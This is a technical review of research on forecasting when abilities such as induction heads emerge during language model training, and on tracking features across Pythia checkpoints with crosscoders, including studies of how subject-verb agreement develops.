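An early forecast is not very useful if it is vague. All 30 of Howe's models acquired the ability within 1,750 steps of one another. Someone who had seen a few earlier runs could have guessed step 6,500 before training began and been wrong by no more than 900 steps. This guess comes much earlier than the previous-token alarm, but the alarm is more precise about the individual run.

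To measure that precision, Howe used split-conformal prediction, which turns past errors into an interval. From the first 15 seeds, Howe estimated how far the ability's arrival tends to fall from the point forecast of alarm + 975 steps, then set the interval wide enough to cover 90% of new cases. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the arrival in all 15 of the other seeds. An interval built the same way around the loss threshold also covered the arrivals, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

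### Blind tests and a rule that scales

Those 15 seeds came from the same configuration as the calibration seeds. Howe then fixed the rule in a public record, trained new models under changed conditions, and scored each set once.

| Test | What changed | Forecast window | Arrivals inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds (not blind) | Only the seed | alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 15 of 15 |
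| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A new language of the same type | alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | Learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 × alarm step | 5 of 5 |

In the first two blind tests the alarm preceded the ability in all 20 runs, by a median of about 1,000 steps.

The forecast window changed before the third test because Howe had found that the delay between alarm and ability was not always the same. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The first two blind tests had happened to keep the overall pace of learning about the same.

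The ratio of the two times held up much better. Across 80 runs under many settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the ability, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. Turning this around gives the rule

predicted step of the ability = 1.19 × step of the alarm

with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, the point forecast is step 5,950 and the window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800. The lead is then somewhere between 550 and 1,800 steps.

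This window is four times as wide as the one from the fixed delay, which would put the arrival between steps 5,825 and 6,125. The fixed delay is the better choice for a run with familiar settings, while the ratio is meant for runs whose pace of learning has changed. The ratio also gives little warning of abilities that form early, because the expected lead is only 19% of the time already elapsed.

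Howe found the ratio by looking back over completed runs, so only the third test provides blind evidence for it. The ratios in that test were between 1.16 and 1.23, close to the predicted 1.19. With only five runs, though, a window that contained the arrival just 60% of the time would still pass the test about one time in 13. Howe has no tested explanation for why the ratio should be near 1.19.

### False alarms and blocked runs

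All these tests used runs in which the ability appeared. A signal that appeared in every run, whether or not the ability followed, could have the same lead time and the same correlation in these tests. To count false alarms, researchers need runs in which the ability never appears.

To test for false alarms, Howe built 15 blocked runs, in which induction could not form. Runs that stopped too soon would not have worked, because the ability might have appeared with more training and the alarm might have been right. Ten of the blocked runs used the same language without any repeated passages, so copying did not help the model. The other five used one-layer transformers, which cannot form the two-step circuit. The previous-token alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

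Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even in the runs without repetition and set off false alarms. But in that language, without repeats, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token doesn't improve its predictions. The highest previous-token scores in these blocked runs were between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold of 0.10, so the runs were too easy a test for false alarms.

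Howe then designed a harder language, in which the next token depends partly on the token before the current one. This makes a previous-token head useful even without an induction head. In ten blocked runs with this language, the plain rule raised a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400, because the previous-token head formed as usual but no induction head could form after it.

The fix was to require a second sign, the slight, gradual improvement in copying that comes before the main jump. The combined rule raises an alarm only when this improvement and the previous-token head are both present at the same evaluation. Neither sign is reliable alone. The gradual improvement raised brief false alarms in two of ten runs with the harder language, and in the original 30 runs its timing was unrelated to when the ability arrived (rank correlation −0.03). The combined rule raised no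 false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten ordinary runs with the harder language, it ranked the seeds in exactly the order in which they gained the ability, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified the rule before training these models, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been chosen afterwards.

Over the whole project, Howe counts 33 blocked runs with no false alarms from the appropriate rule. That is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and only if future failures resemble the ones tested. A rule's false-alarm rate can change greatly between sets of blocked runs, as when the plain rule went from no false alarms in one language to ten out of ten in the next.

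Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples, give further reasons for caution. One statistical signal seemed to forecast generalisation 34,200 steps ahead, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms on new runs in which generalisation was blocked. It had mainly been detecting the experimenter's changes to training. Another forecaster, tuned to avoid false alarms, had a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs but lost its advantage when the training method changed. It had avoided false alarms by relying on the size of the network's weights, which the new method altered.

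### Checks on Pythia and OLMo

Howe found the same order of events in five Pythia models, which were trained on real text and range from 70 million to 410 million parameters. The previous-token head came first. At 1.07 billion tokens (step 512), its score was already 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of the climb near step 400, which is somewhat early for Pythia, but it correctly implies that models of different sizes should change at about the same time.

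At 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 and a copy advantage of 0.71 nats. Its copy advantage crossed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion tokens. An OLMo-2 model had a previous-token score of 0.22 and no copying ability at one billion tokens, but it could copy at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe examined. Howe had fixed the thresholds before looking at either model.

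These checks support the order of events, but they cannot test the 1.19 rule. In OLMo-2, for instance, the ability could have appeared anywhere between one and 21 billion tokens. Xu found an apparent exception in another OLMo model, which had at least three strong induction heads at 23 billion tokens but did not reach 30 heads with previous-token attention until 117 billion. However, an induction circuit can work with a single previous-token head, so reaching 30 shows how widespread the pattern had become, not when it first appeared.

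Howe also reports that Pythia-70M partly lost its induction ability after gaining it, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecast of when the ability first appears therefore does not predict whether it will last. Late changes in the score can also distort the measured date of arrival. Howe first defined arrival as the point when the score reached half of the run's highest value, but an extreme value late in one Pythia run made that definition unusable. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

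Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a similar forecast on the public models themselves. Dong counts a head as formed when its score passes 0.5. In five Pythia models, the induction head formed at 1.241 times the training step at which the previous-token head formed. Dong then kept that ratio fixed to forecast when induction heads would form in six other Pythia models. All six forecasts were within 25% of the observed step, with a median error of 5%. The ratio in OLMo-1B was 1.244.

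This evidence is weaker than it looks. Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, so Dong estimated the crossing points by interpolation. In Howe's measurements, the induction score rises from almost nothing to 0.93 within that gap, and the previous-token score probably passes 0.5 there too. The ratios could therefore be nearly identical partly because Dong interpolated similar curves between the same two checkpoints. All the Pythia models also share one batch size and context size and change at about the same step, so forecasting the same step for every model might have worked about as well. Dong compared the forecasts with those from 200 randomly chosen heads, which were off by 42.5%. This makes it unlikely that any head would work, but it does not rule out that a single fixed forecast would. Dong's 1.24 is close to Howe's 1.19, but this is not strong confirmation either,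 because Howe's alarm used a threshold of 0.10 and Dong's used 0.5.

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, for ten seeds at each of five sizes. Howe's argument that public checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual seeds, because each configuration has only one run, is therefore no longer quite right. The spacing of the checkpoints is a harder obstacle. If Pythia's seeds differ as little as Howe's did, all ten could acquire induction between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 and look the same. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) ran into this limit while studying how training examples affect induction, and trained a small transformer from scratch with more frequent checkpoints.

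### How far the result extends

Howe's evidence covers one ability in two-layer models trained on synthetic languages. The seeds also learned it at similar times. The slowest took 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest, just above the 1.3 minimum Howe had set in advance for the experiment to count. Ranking 30 seeds within such a narrow range is a demanding test of precision, but it does not show how well the rule would work if some seeds took several times as long as others or never learned the ability.

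Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. They gave each model a string followed by the same string without its last token, and recorded when the missing token became the model's top prediction. The training step at which this happened varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds at each of the two sizes succeeded, and larger models tended to succeed sooner.

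The last finding does not necessarily contradict the equation of Aoyama and colleagues, in which model size has no effect, because the two studies measure different things. The equation predicts when an attention score first rises. Baherwani and colleagues measured when a model answered one particular prompt correctly, which may require more than a newly formed head, and they found that the timing changed with the prompt. A forecast of when a circuit forms may therefore be a poor forecast of when a user would notice the ability.

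The same study gives some reason to look for early signs in attention heads. The researchers took the last checkpoint before a model succeeded and gave selected heads the attention patterns they had at the next checkpoint, leaving the parameters unchanged. Changing 16 heads this way recovered much of the later model's probability for the correct token. This suggests that, on these tasks, the earlier model failed largely because of where its heads attended. The experiment gives no advance warning of the ability, since the patterns come from a checkpoint that already has it.

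The largest obstacle is that Howe already knew from research on finished models to watch the previous-token head. Most abilities that developers might want to forecast have no known precursor, and Howe says that finding one takes interpretability research, which the forecasting method cannot replace. A developer of a very large model would also usually have only one run, so they could not measure the usual delay across seeds or count false alarms in blocked runs. Howe suggests building blocked runs at larger scales by removing the training signal that an ability needs, but this again requires knowing what the signal is.

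Xu describes a possible early sign that does not depend on a known circuit, which would make it more widely useful. The sign is a high participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across many inputs. In one Pythia-1B head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and the head passed Xu's threshold for induction at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. The true lead was probably shorter, because Xu examined no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. Xu also sampled ten final induction heads from three models, and in all ten the ratio was high at or before formation.

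Xu chose those ten heads because they had become induction heads. The participation ratio also rises in heads that develop other functions, including heads that come to attend mostly to the first token of a text. Someone watching the ratio during training could tell that a head was becoming specialised, but would need a separate test for each possible function to learn what the head would do.

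## One set of features tracked across 32 checkpoints of Pythia

An attention score can track only a function that a researcher has already defined. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces thousands of features that researchers label afterwards. But separately trained SAEs number their features differently, so researchers cannot use the numbers to trace when a feature formed or whether it lasted. Ge and colleagues avoided this problem by training one crosscoder on 32 Pythia checkpoints at once, which let them follow up to 98,304 features from the untrained model to the finished one.

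### Ways to follow a feature

The most direct approach is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, then match features by their output directions or by the texts that activate them. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) calls this error-prone, because even SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different features. If a feature has no match in the next checkpoint's SAE, the model may have lost it, or the second SAE may have divided the same information differently.

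Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, carry one SAE forward instead. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, uses its parameters as the starting point for the next checkpoint's SAE, and repeats this to the end of training. Each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The method relies on activations changing slowly. Under idealised assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that one training step moves an activation vector by at most

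η · L · G

where η is the learning rate, G is the largest gradient, and L measures how strongly the activations respond to the parameters. The bound covers a single step. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and small changes can add up over that distance, so the proof does not guarantee that a feature keeps its number.

In Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues found features for single tokens, such as "century", from the start. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later and mostly gradually. To measure this, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated a feature most strongly at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they measured how similar the model's activations on those tokens were to one another, compared with activations on randomly chosen tokens. Among 256 sampled features, some kept their meaning, some began as noise and became coherent,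 and some changed from one meaning to another. These last changes are hard to interpret because the model may have changed or the SAE may have reused the same feature number for something else.

A crosscoder rules out that kind of reuse. All the checkpoints share one underlying activity level for each feature on a given token, so a feature cannot fire on "century" at one checkpoint and on user authentication at another. If the model's own feature changed that much, the crosscoder would need two features to describe it. But a crosscoder can't be trained until all its checkpoints are available. SAE-Track can run alongside the language model's training, so it would suit forecasting better, although Xu and colleagues did not use it for that.

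Sharing one dictionary could also make the reconstruction worse. He et al. measured this by fitting dictionaries to the rows of the unembedding instead of to activations. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final residual stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it has one row per token.

| Dictionary for Pythia-160M's unembedding | Variance explained | Features active per row | Parameters |
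|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints | 77.6% | about 204 of 8,192 | 403 million |
| 32 separate SAEs | 72.9–82.4% | 925–1,150 of 8,192 | 12.6 million each, 403 million in total |

The crosscoder's shared dictionary reconstructed the rows about as well as the separate SAEs did, with roughly a fifth as many active features. The comparison is not quite even, because the crosscoder trained for 300 passes over the rows and the SAEs for 100. When Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on activations with the same settings, the methods performed about equally at each checkpoint, with the crosscoder slightly ahead on the last one. So sharing a dictionary seems to reduce accuracy very little. He and colleagues found that an SAE trained only on the final checkpoint did poorly on early ones.

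### The equations and the decoder norm

For each token, the crosscoder takes the activity vectors hₜ that the model produces at every checkpoint t, all from the same layer. It turns them into one list z of feature activities and then rebuilds each checkpoint's vector separately:

encoder: z = σ(Σₜ Eₜ · hₜ + b)

decoder: ĥₜ = Dₜ · z + cₜ

Each checkpoint has its own matrices Eₜ and Dₜ. Column i of Dₜ, written Dₜ,ᵢ, is the output vector of feature i at checkpoint t, and its length ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ is the decoder norm. Training minimises

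loss = Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ · Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ · ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖)

The function Ω penalises a feature according to the size of its contribution at each checkpoint. If the feature does not help to rebuild the activity at step 512, the crosscoder can reduce the loss by shrinking the feature's decoder norm there and keeping it large elsewhere. Suppose a feature has activity 5 on some token, with a decoder norm of 0.02 at step 512 and 0.8 at step 143,000. It then adds a vector of length 0.1 at the early checkpoint and 4 at the late one. The decoder norm therefore measures how strongly the model has the feature at each point in training.

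Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so that it does not keep shrinking features that are clearly present. They also let a feature fire at a checkpoint only if zᵢ · ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ exceeds a learned threshold. As a side effect, absent features keep a small decoder norm instead of falling to zero. When measuring how long features last, they counted a feature as present if its norm was above 0.3.

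The penalty encourages decoder norms to differ, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) notes, so a low norm doesn't prove that a feature is absent. To check whether the norm tracks a feature's presence, Ge and colleagues trained a linear probe for each feature and checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activity alone, whether the feature fires on a token. The probe's error should be high where the model lacks the feature. Across checkpoints, the correlation between error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 over features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

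This is good support for using the norm to follow a single feature over time. However, the test used a small crosscoder with 6,144 features, and the crosscoder supplied the labels that the probes had to predict. A low probe error means that the pattern can be read linearly from a checkpoint's activity, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the pattern.

The encoder also sums information from all the checkpoints, so whether a feature counts as active on a token at step 512 depends partly on what the model computes at step 143,000. The decoder norm at step 512 measures how much the early model's activity follows a pattern that the crosscoder may have learned mainly from later models.

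### Features present at the start and features that form later

Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 800 million tokens of text, using activations from the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features followed one of two courses. Initialisation features were present before training, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. They mostly respond to particular tokens, which a network with random parameters can still tell apart. Emergent features had small decoder norms until about step 1,000, then grew either abruptly or gradually and peaked at various points.

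The balance between the two groups depends on the layer. In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from the start. Most of the middle layers resembled the layer in the main analysis.

Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is a high share, because only 21 checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at just 66%. A low share is harder to interpret, because a feature that formed at step 47,000 and never disappeared would be present at only 25%.

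The proportions of lasting and fading features may also depend on the dictionary. He and colleagues sorted the features of Pythia-160M's unembedding by fixed rules. When they raised the weight of the sparsity penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 for the same language model, the share classed as persistent rose from 1.2% to 82.7%. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 had a similar effect in Pythia-1B, where the share of early features that decayed fell from 24% to 0.02%. These figures are for unembedding weights, and Ge and colleagues' activation features could be more stable. Still, a claim like "most features persist" needs to be reported with the dictionary's settings.

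Ge and colleagues also followed the direction of each emergent feature's output vector. The directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles. The vectors then rotated slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. Part of the sharp turn may be an artefact, because emergent features have very short output vectors before step 1,000, and the direction of a very short vector can be mostly noise.

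SAE-Track, which fixes every output vector's length at one, independently supports the slower rotation. Xu and colleagues found that directions changed substantially over training and often kept changing after a feature's meaning had settled. Matching features by direction is therefore risky when checkpoints are far apart. A vector found at the end of training may also be the wrong one to ablate or amplify at an early checkpoint, even if the early model has the same feature.

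### Whether step 1,000 is a real turning point

Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a feature that started to grow at step 600 would first become visible at step 1,000. The next checkpoint is at step 2,000, so the timing of features that start to grow after step 1,000 is also uncertain.

The learning-rate warm-up is another possible explanation. Pythia's learning rate starts very low and rises steadily until step 1,430. Features had already appeared at the step-1,000 checkpoint, when the rate was about 70% of its peak, so the end of the warm-up cannot have triggered their growth. The rising rate could still have influenced when that growth began.

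He and colleagues tested the effect of the warm-up on the unembedding. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, several kinds of change in the unembedding's features occurred together between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the warm-up ended during this window. This timing was more robust than the shares of lasting and fading features, since 20 of 21 dictionaries with different settings gave the same window. They then trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Halving the warm-up to 715 steps did not change when the typical unembedding feature peaked, but changing the learning rate of the unembedding alone did. The typical feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times that rate.

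The end of warm-up is therefore unlikely to set the timing in the unembedding. However, each setting had only one run, and most of the checkpoints compared were a factor of two apart, so a moderate shift would not have shown up. Nobody has run the same test on the middle-layer features that Ge and colleagues followed.

Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds and on a GPT-2 model from Stanford. Emergent features began to rise around step 1,000 in all three. Fitting a crosscoder to a different text collection, or to only 16 checkpoints, also gave nearly the same result. The GPT-2 result is the most informative because the other tests used Pythia models with the same training schedule and gap between checkpoints. In OLMo-2-7B, the strongest window for changes in the unembedding was between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but He and colleagues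 could not distinguish it from chance. A safer description is that many middle-layer features in the small Pythia and GPT-2 models become visible in the first one or two per cent of training.

### Learning word frequencies first

The training loss falls steeply before most emergent features appear. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first goes through a "statistical learning phase", in which it learns simple statistics of the text, and then a "feature learning phase". The simplest statistics are unigram frequencies (how often each token occurs) and bigram frequencies (how often one token directly follows another).

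To test this, they compared the model's predicted frequencies P with the real frequencies Q in a sample of 10 million tokens:

divergence = Σ P · log(P / Q)

The divergence is zero when the two match. It fell quickly to a low value early in training for both unigrams and bigrams. At about the same time, the training loss approached the lowest value a predictor could reach from unigram and bigram frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model at first learns little beyond these frequencies.

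They also estimated how much room the features occupy in the residual stream. At one checkpoint, with D̂ᵢ as the output vector Dᵢ scaled to length one,

dimensionality of feature i = ‖Dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (D̂ᵢ · Dⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. If two equally long features point the same way and overlap with no others, each has a dimensionality of 1/2. In Pythia-160M, the features' total dimensionality fell at first, then rose around step 1,000, and eventually reached about 70% of the available 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features present at initialisation become compressed to make room for new ones. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed the same trend but a smaller total, which they attribute to its dictionary being too small. The total therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

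The two-phase account fits the broad timing, but an experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the phases overlap. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", in which the subject is several words away from the missing verb. By step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. A similar probe was 60% accurate before the model was trained. The probe could not have memorised which test nouns were plural, because none of them appeared as subjects in its training prompts.

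Word-pair frequencies cannot supply this information, because the last word of the prompt, "cabinet", is singular whether the subject is "key" or "keys". The model must therefore have been moving some information about the subject to the end of the prompt before the point in training when most emergent features become visible. Perhaps the relevant features were too weak or too few for a crosscoder to detect in the middle layer. A model whose predictions closely fit word frequencies may still have learned more than those frequencies.

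At step 512, the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. He et al. attribute the gap to the unembedding, which is still learning and does not yet read the direction that holds the information. In the 31-million-parameter models, a similar gap closed sooner when the unembedding learned faster, so part of the delay between having information and showing it in the output depends on how fast this matrix learns.

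This gap could give forecasters an early internal sign of an ability, but a probe can also succeed when the ability does not follow. When He and colleagues asked the fully trained Pythia-6.9B which of two numbers was greater, a probe could read the answer from the hidden state with almost perfect accuracy, but the model chose correctly only 63% of the time. A forecast based on the probe would have predicted an ability that the model still did not reliably have at the end of training. The same kind of probe already scored 86% before training, so its later accuracy should be compared with that starting point.

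### Simple features, complex features and induction

Ge and colleagues tested whether simpler features form first. They picked 100 emergent features at random and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of each from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts), based on the ten texts that activated it most. The rating had a correlation of 0.309 with the step at which the feature peaked (p = 0.002). More complex features therefore probably tend to peak later, but a linear fit would account for only about 10% of the variation in timing.

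The order is clearer for three types that they could identify by rule in Pythia-6.9B:

| Type of feature | What activates it | Number found | Typical time of emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | A particular preceding token | 230 | steps 1,000–5,000 |
| Induction | A token whose earlier occurrence helps predict what comes next | 827 | mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |
| Context-sensitive | Many tokens within one kind of passage | 822 | mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |

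Previous-token features appeared before induction features, which is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. In the Pythia models studied by Howe and by Yin and Steinhardt, induction heads had formed by about step 1,000, and Howe's models could already copy random sequences by then. Surprisingly, most of the features that Ge and colleagues call induction features took at least ten times as many steps to appear, so their appearance cannot mark when the ability to copy began.

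One possible reason is that a crosscoder sometimes represents a single developing concept as several features in succession. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages with repeated text. Each was present during a different part of training, and appeared and disappeared abruptly. Larger dictionaries produced more of these features, but almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. A feature that seems to form at step 30,000 may therefore be a refined version of a much earlier one. Ge and colleagues describe this splitting as rare and mostly confined to features that fire often. They did not test whether it explains the late dates in Pythia-6.9B.

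### Removing features and keeping only a few

To connect features with abilities, Ge and colleagues used the 98,304-feature crosscoder for Pythia-160M and three kinds of task, with 1,000 examples for each task or variant:

- In subject-verb agreement, the model had to prefer the right verb form, as in "The teachers near the desk are". There were four variants.
- In induction, it had to copy a capital letter that had followed the same random tokens earlier.
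- In indirect object identification, it had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

They ranked the features by attribution score, which they calculated using the gradient averaged over ten points between the activities on the two paired sentences. This method, called integrated gradients, is more accurate than using the gradient at one point when the model's response is not linear. The induction task has no natural paired sentence, so for that task they measured the effect of reducing the activity to zero. They averaged each feature's score over all 32 checkpoints and removed the highest-ranked features. In a separate test, they removed everything except those features.

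Across the checkpoints, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the model's performance on agreement and induction, and keeping a few tens was enough to restore most of it. Ge and colleagues repeated both tests with random sets of features on one agreement variant, and these had far less effect. The features that mattered most for agreement changed during training. Features for plural nouns came first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later, with several being the strongest contributor at different points in training.

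Ge and colleagues conclude that they identified "necessary and sufficient task components". Their results for indirect objects do not support the claim of sufficiency. Removing the top features harmed performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. The researchers suggest that the features that separate the two names are only part of what the task requires.

Even for the other tasks, "necessary" and "sufficient" have narrow meanings. "Necessary" applies to a group of features, so a single member might be dispensable. "Sufficient" refers to the keep-only test at one layer. The researchers left all the attention heads and MLPs in place and restricted only what passed from the sixth layer to the layers above it. This is a real bottleneck, because later layers get information about the text only from the residual stream. But it is a milder test than keeping a few components and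 ablating the rest of the network.

The crosscoder's reconstruction error complicates both tests. The features reproduce most of the variation in the model's activity, but roughly a tenth to a fifth is left over. For attribution, Ge and colleagues wrote the activity as an exact sum:

hₜ = Σᵢ zᵢ · Dₜ,ᵢ + cₜ + error

The paper does not specify whether the error term stayed in place during the ablations. If it did, the keep-only test preserved some information that belongs to no feature, and the chosen features may look more sufficient than they are. In the removal test, the same information would reduce the damage and make the features look less necessary. The random sets partly address this concern, at least for the agreement variant on which they were tested. If the error term alone were enough to perform the task, keeping random features would have worked nearly as well as keeping the chosen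 ones.

He and colleagues reported the effect of reconstruction error directly in a similar test on the unembedding. They took hidden states from Pythia-1B at step 1,000 and read them with the final checkpoint's unembedding, which gave the right verb form for 92.5% of the test prompts. Replacing that unembedding with the dictionary's reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, to 90.0%. Removing eight of the 24,576 features then lowered it to 48.7%, while keeping only those eight gave 93.8%. Removing eight comparable random features gave 93.1%, and keeping only those gave 46.3%. Since chance is 50%, the eight original features account for essentially the whole choice of verb form in this combination of early hidden states and a late unembedding.

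The tests by Ge and colleagues explain performance that is already known rather than forecast it. They fit the crosscoder with the final checkpoint included and ranked its features using averages over all of training, so an observer at step 5,000 could not have produced the same list. A forecaster would have to fit the crosscoder and rank its features using only the checkpoints available so far. The memory and computation required would also grow during training, in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

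## Subject-verb agreement: a stable ability with a changing mechanism

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to match "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before it. Pythia models learn this within the first 2% of training and mostly keep the ability, but the mechanism behind it changes for much longer. Ge and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia-160M, where different features contributed most to agreement at different points in training. Later work has followed the change through features, neurons and attention heads, which makes agreement a good test of how well an early mechanism predicts a later one.

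### How models learn to choose "are"

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, measured accuracy separately for several kinds of sentence in Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. At first the models nearly always gave "is", the more common word in the training text, a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject. For verbs such as "admire", where the plural form is more common, the early preference was for the plural.

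Between about steps 128 and 512, the models began to match the verb to the nearest noun. They improved on "The keys are" and "The keys to the cabinets are", but got worse on "The key to the cabinets is". After that, accuracy rose on every kind of sentence. "The keys to the cabinet are" is hard because "is" is the more common verb and "cabinet" is the nearest noun, so both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Average accuracy hid these changes because the models improved on some sentences while getting worse on others.

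Yao and colleagues used a stricter test. A model got credit for a pair of phrases, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", only if it chose the right verb after both. A model that follows either shortcut gives the same answer twice and gets no credit. The paper uses the key and cabinet example to illustrate the test, but the 192 test pairs use nouns for people, as in "The guard near the doctors", and the verb pairs "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have".

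Up to step 512, all ten Pythia-410M seeds got less than 2% of the pairs right. Their median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 (range 88.5% to 100%) and 91.7% at the end of training. In Pythia-1B, accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, while the average agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The ability is therefore mostly stable, but the final Pythia-1B model still makes mistakes when the noun before the verb differs in number from the subject.

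### Measuring when a feature matters

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut looked for the features that drive the choice of verb at different points in training. They tracked accuracy on agreement tests and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints, then selected the checkpoints where either measure changed markedly, along with the final checkpoint.

| Model | Checkpoints selected, in tokens of training | Triplet for the main analysis |
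|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 1, 4 and 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 4 billion, 33 billion and 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 6, 55 and 341 billion |

For Pythia, these are roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The researchers trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on each triplet, using 400 million tokens of text. This took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. With only three checkpoints, the method can show that a feature became important between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but not when within that range.

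A decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present, which is not the same as how much it affects the verb. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE). For "The keys to the cabinet", the calculation is

m = log p(is) − log p(are)

IE = m with the feature set to zero − m with the feature left alone

If removing a feature moves m from −3.0 to −2.6, its indirect effect is 0.4. A positive value means that the feature supports the correct verb. The researchers estimated these effects with integrated gradients instead of ablating each of the 16,384 features, so the values are attribution scores and carry the usual limits of attribution. They then compared each feature's effect across the three checkpoints:

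relative indirect effect of feature i at checkpoint c = |IE of i at c| / Σ |IE of i|, summed over the three checkpoints

The result for each feature is a vector of three numbers that add up to one. For example, Pythia's feature 15950, which responds to regular plural nouns such as "keys", has the vector [0.11, 0.69, 0.20]. The feature therefore matters about six times as much at 4 billion tokens as at 1 billion, and it loses most of that importance by the end of training. To illustrate the calculation with invented effects, 0.22, 1.38 and 0.40 would produce this vector when each is divided by their total of 2.00.

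The vector does not show how much a feature matters overall, because effects a tenth as large would give the same vector. The researchers dealt with this by first selecting the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The absolute values also hide the direction of an effect, so a feature that supports the correct verb at one checkpoint and opposes it at another can appear to play the same role at both.

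To check the estimates, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the top ten features one at a time and compared the damage between pairs of checkpoints. The ratio of the damage correlated more closely with the relative indirect effect (average rank correlation of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo) than with the decoder norm (0.787 and 0.843). For one kind of sentence, the norm's correlation fell to 0.316 when they compared Pythia's two earliest checkpoints. The relative indirect effect is therefore a better guide than the decoder norm to when a leading feature matters, especially early in training.

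### From word endings to grammatical classes

The person labelling the features did not see their relative indirect effects. These are some of the labels for Pythia-1B:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
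| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

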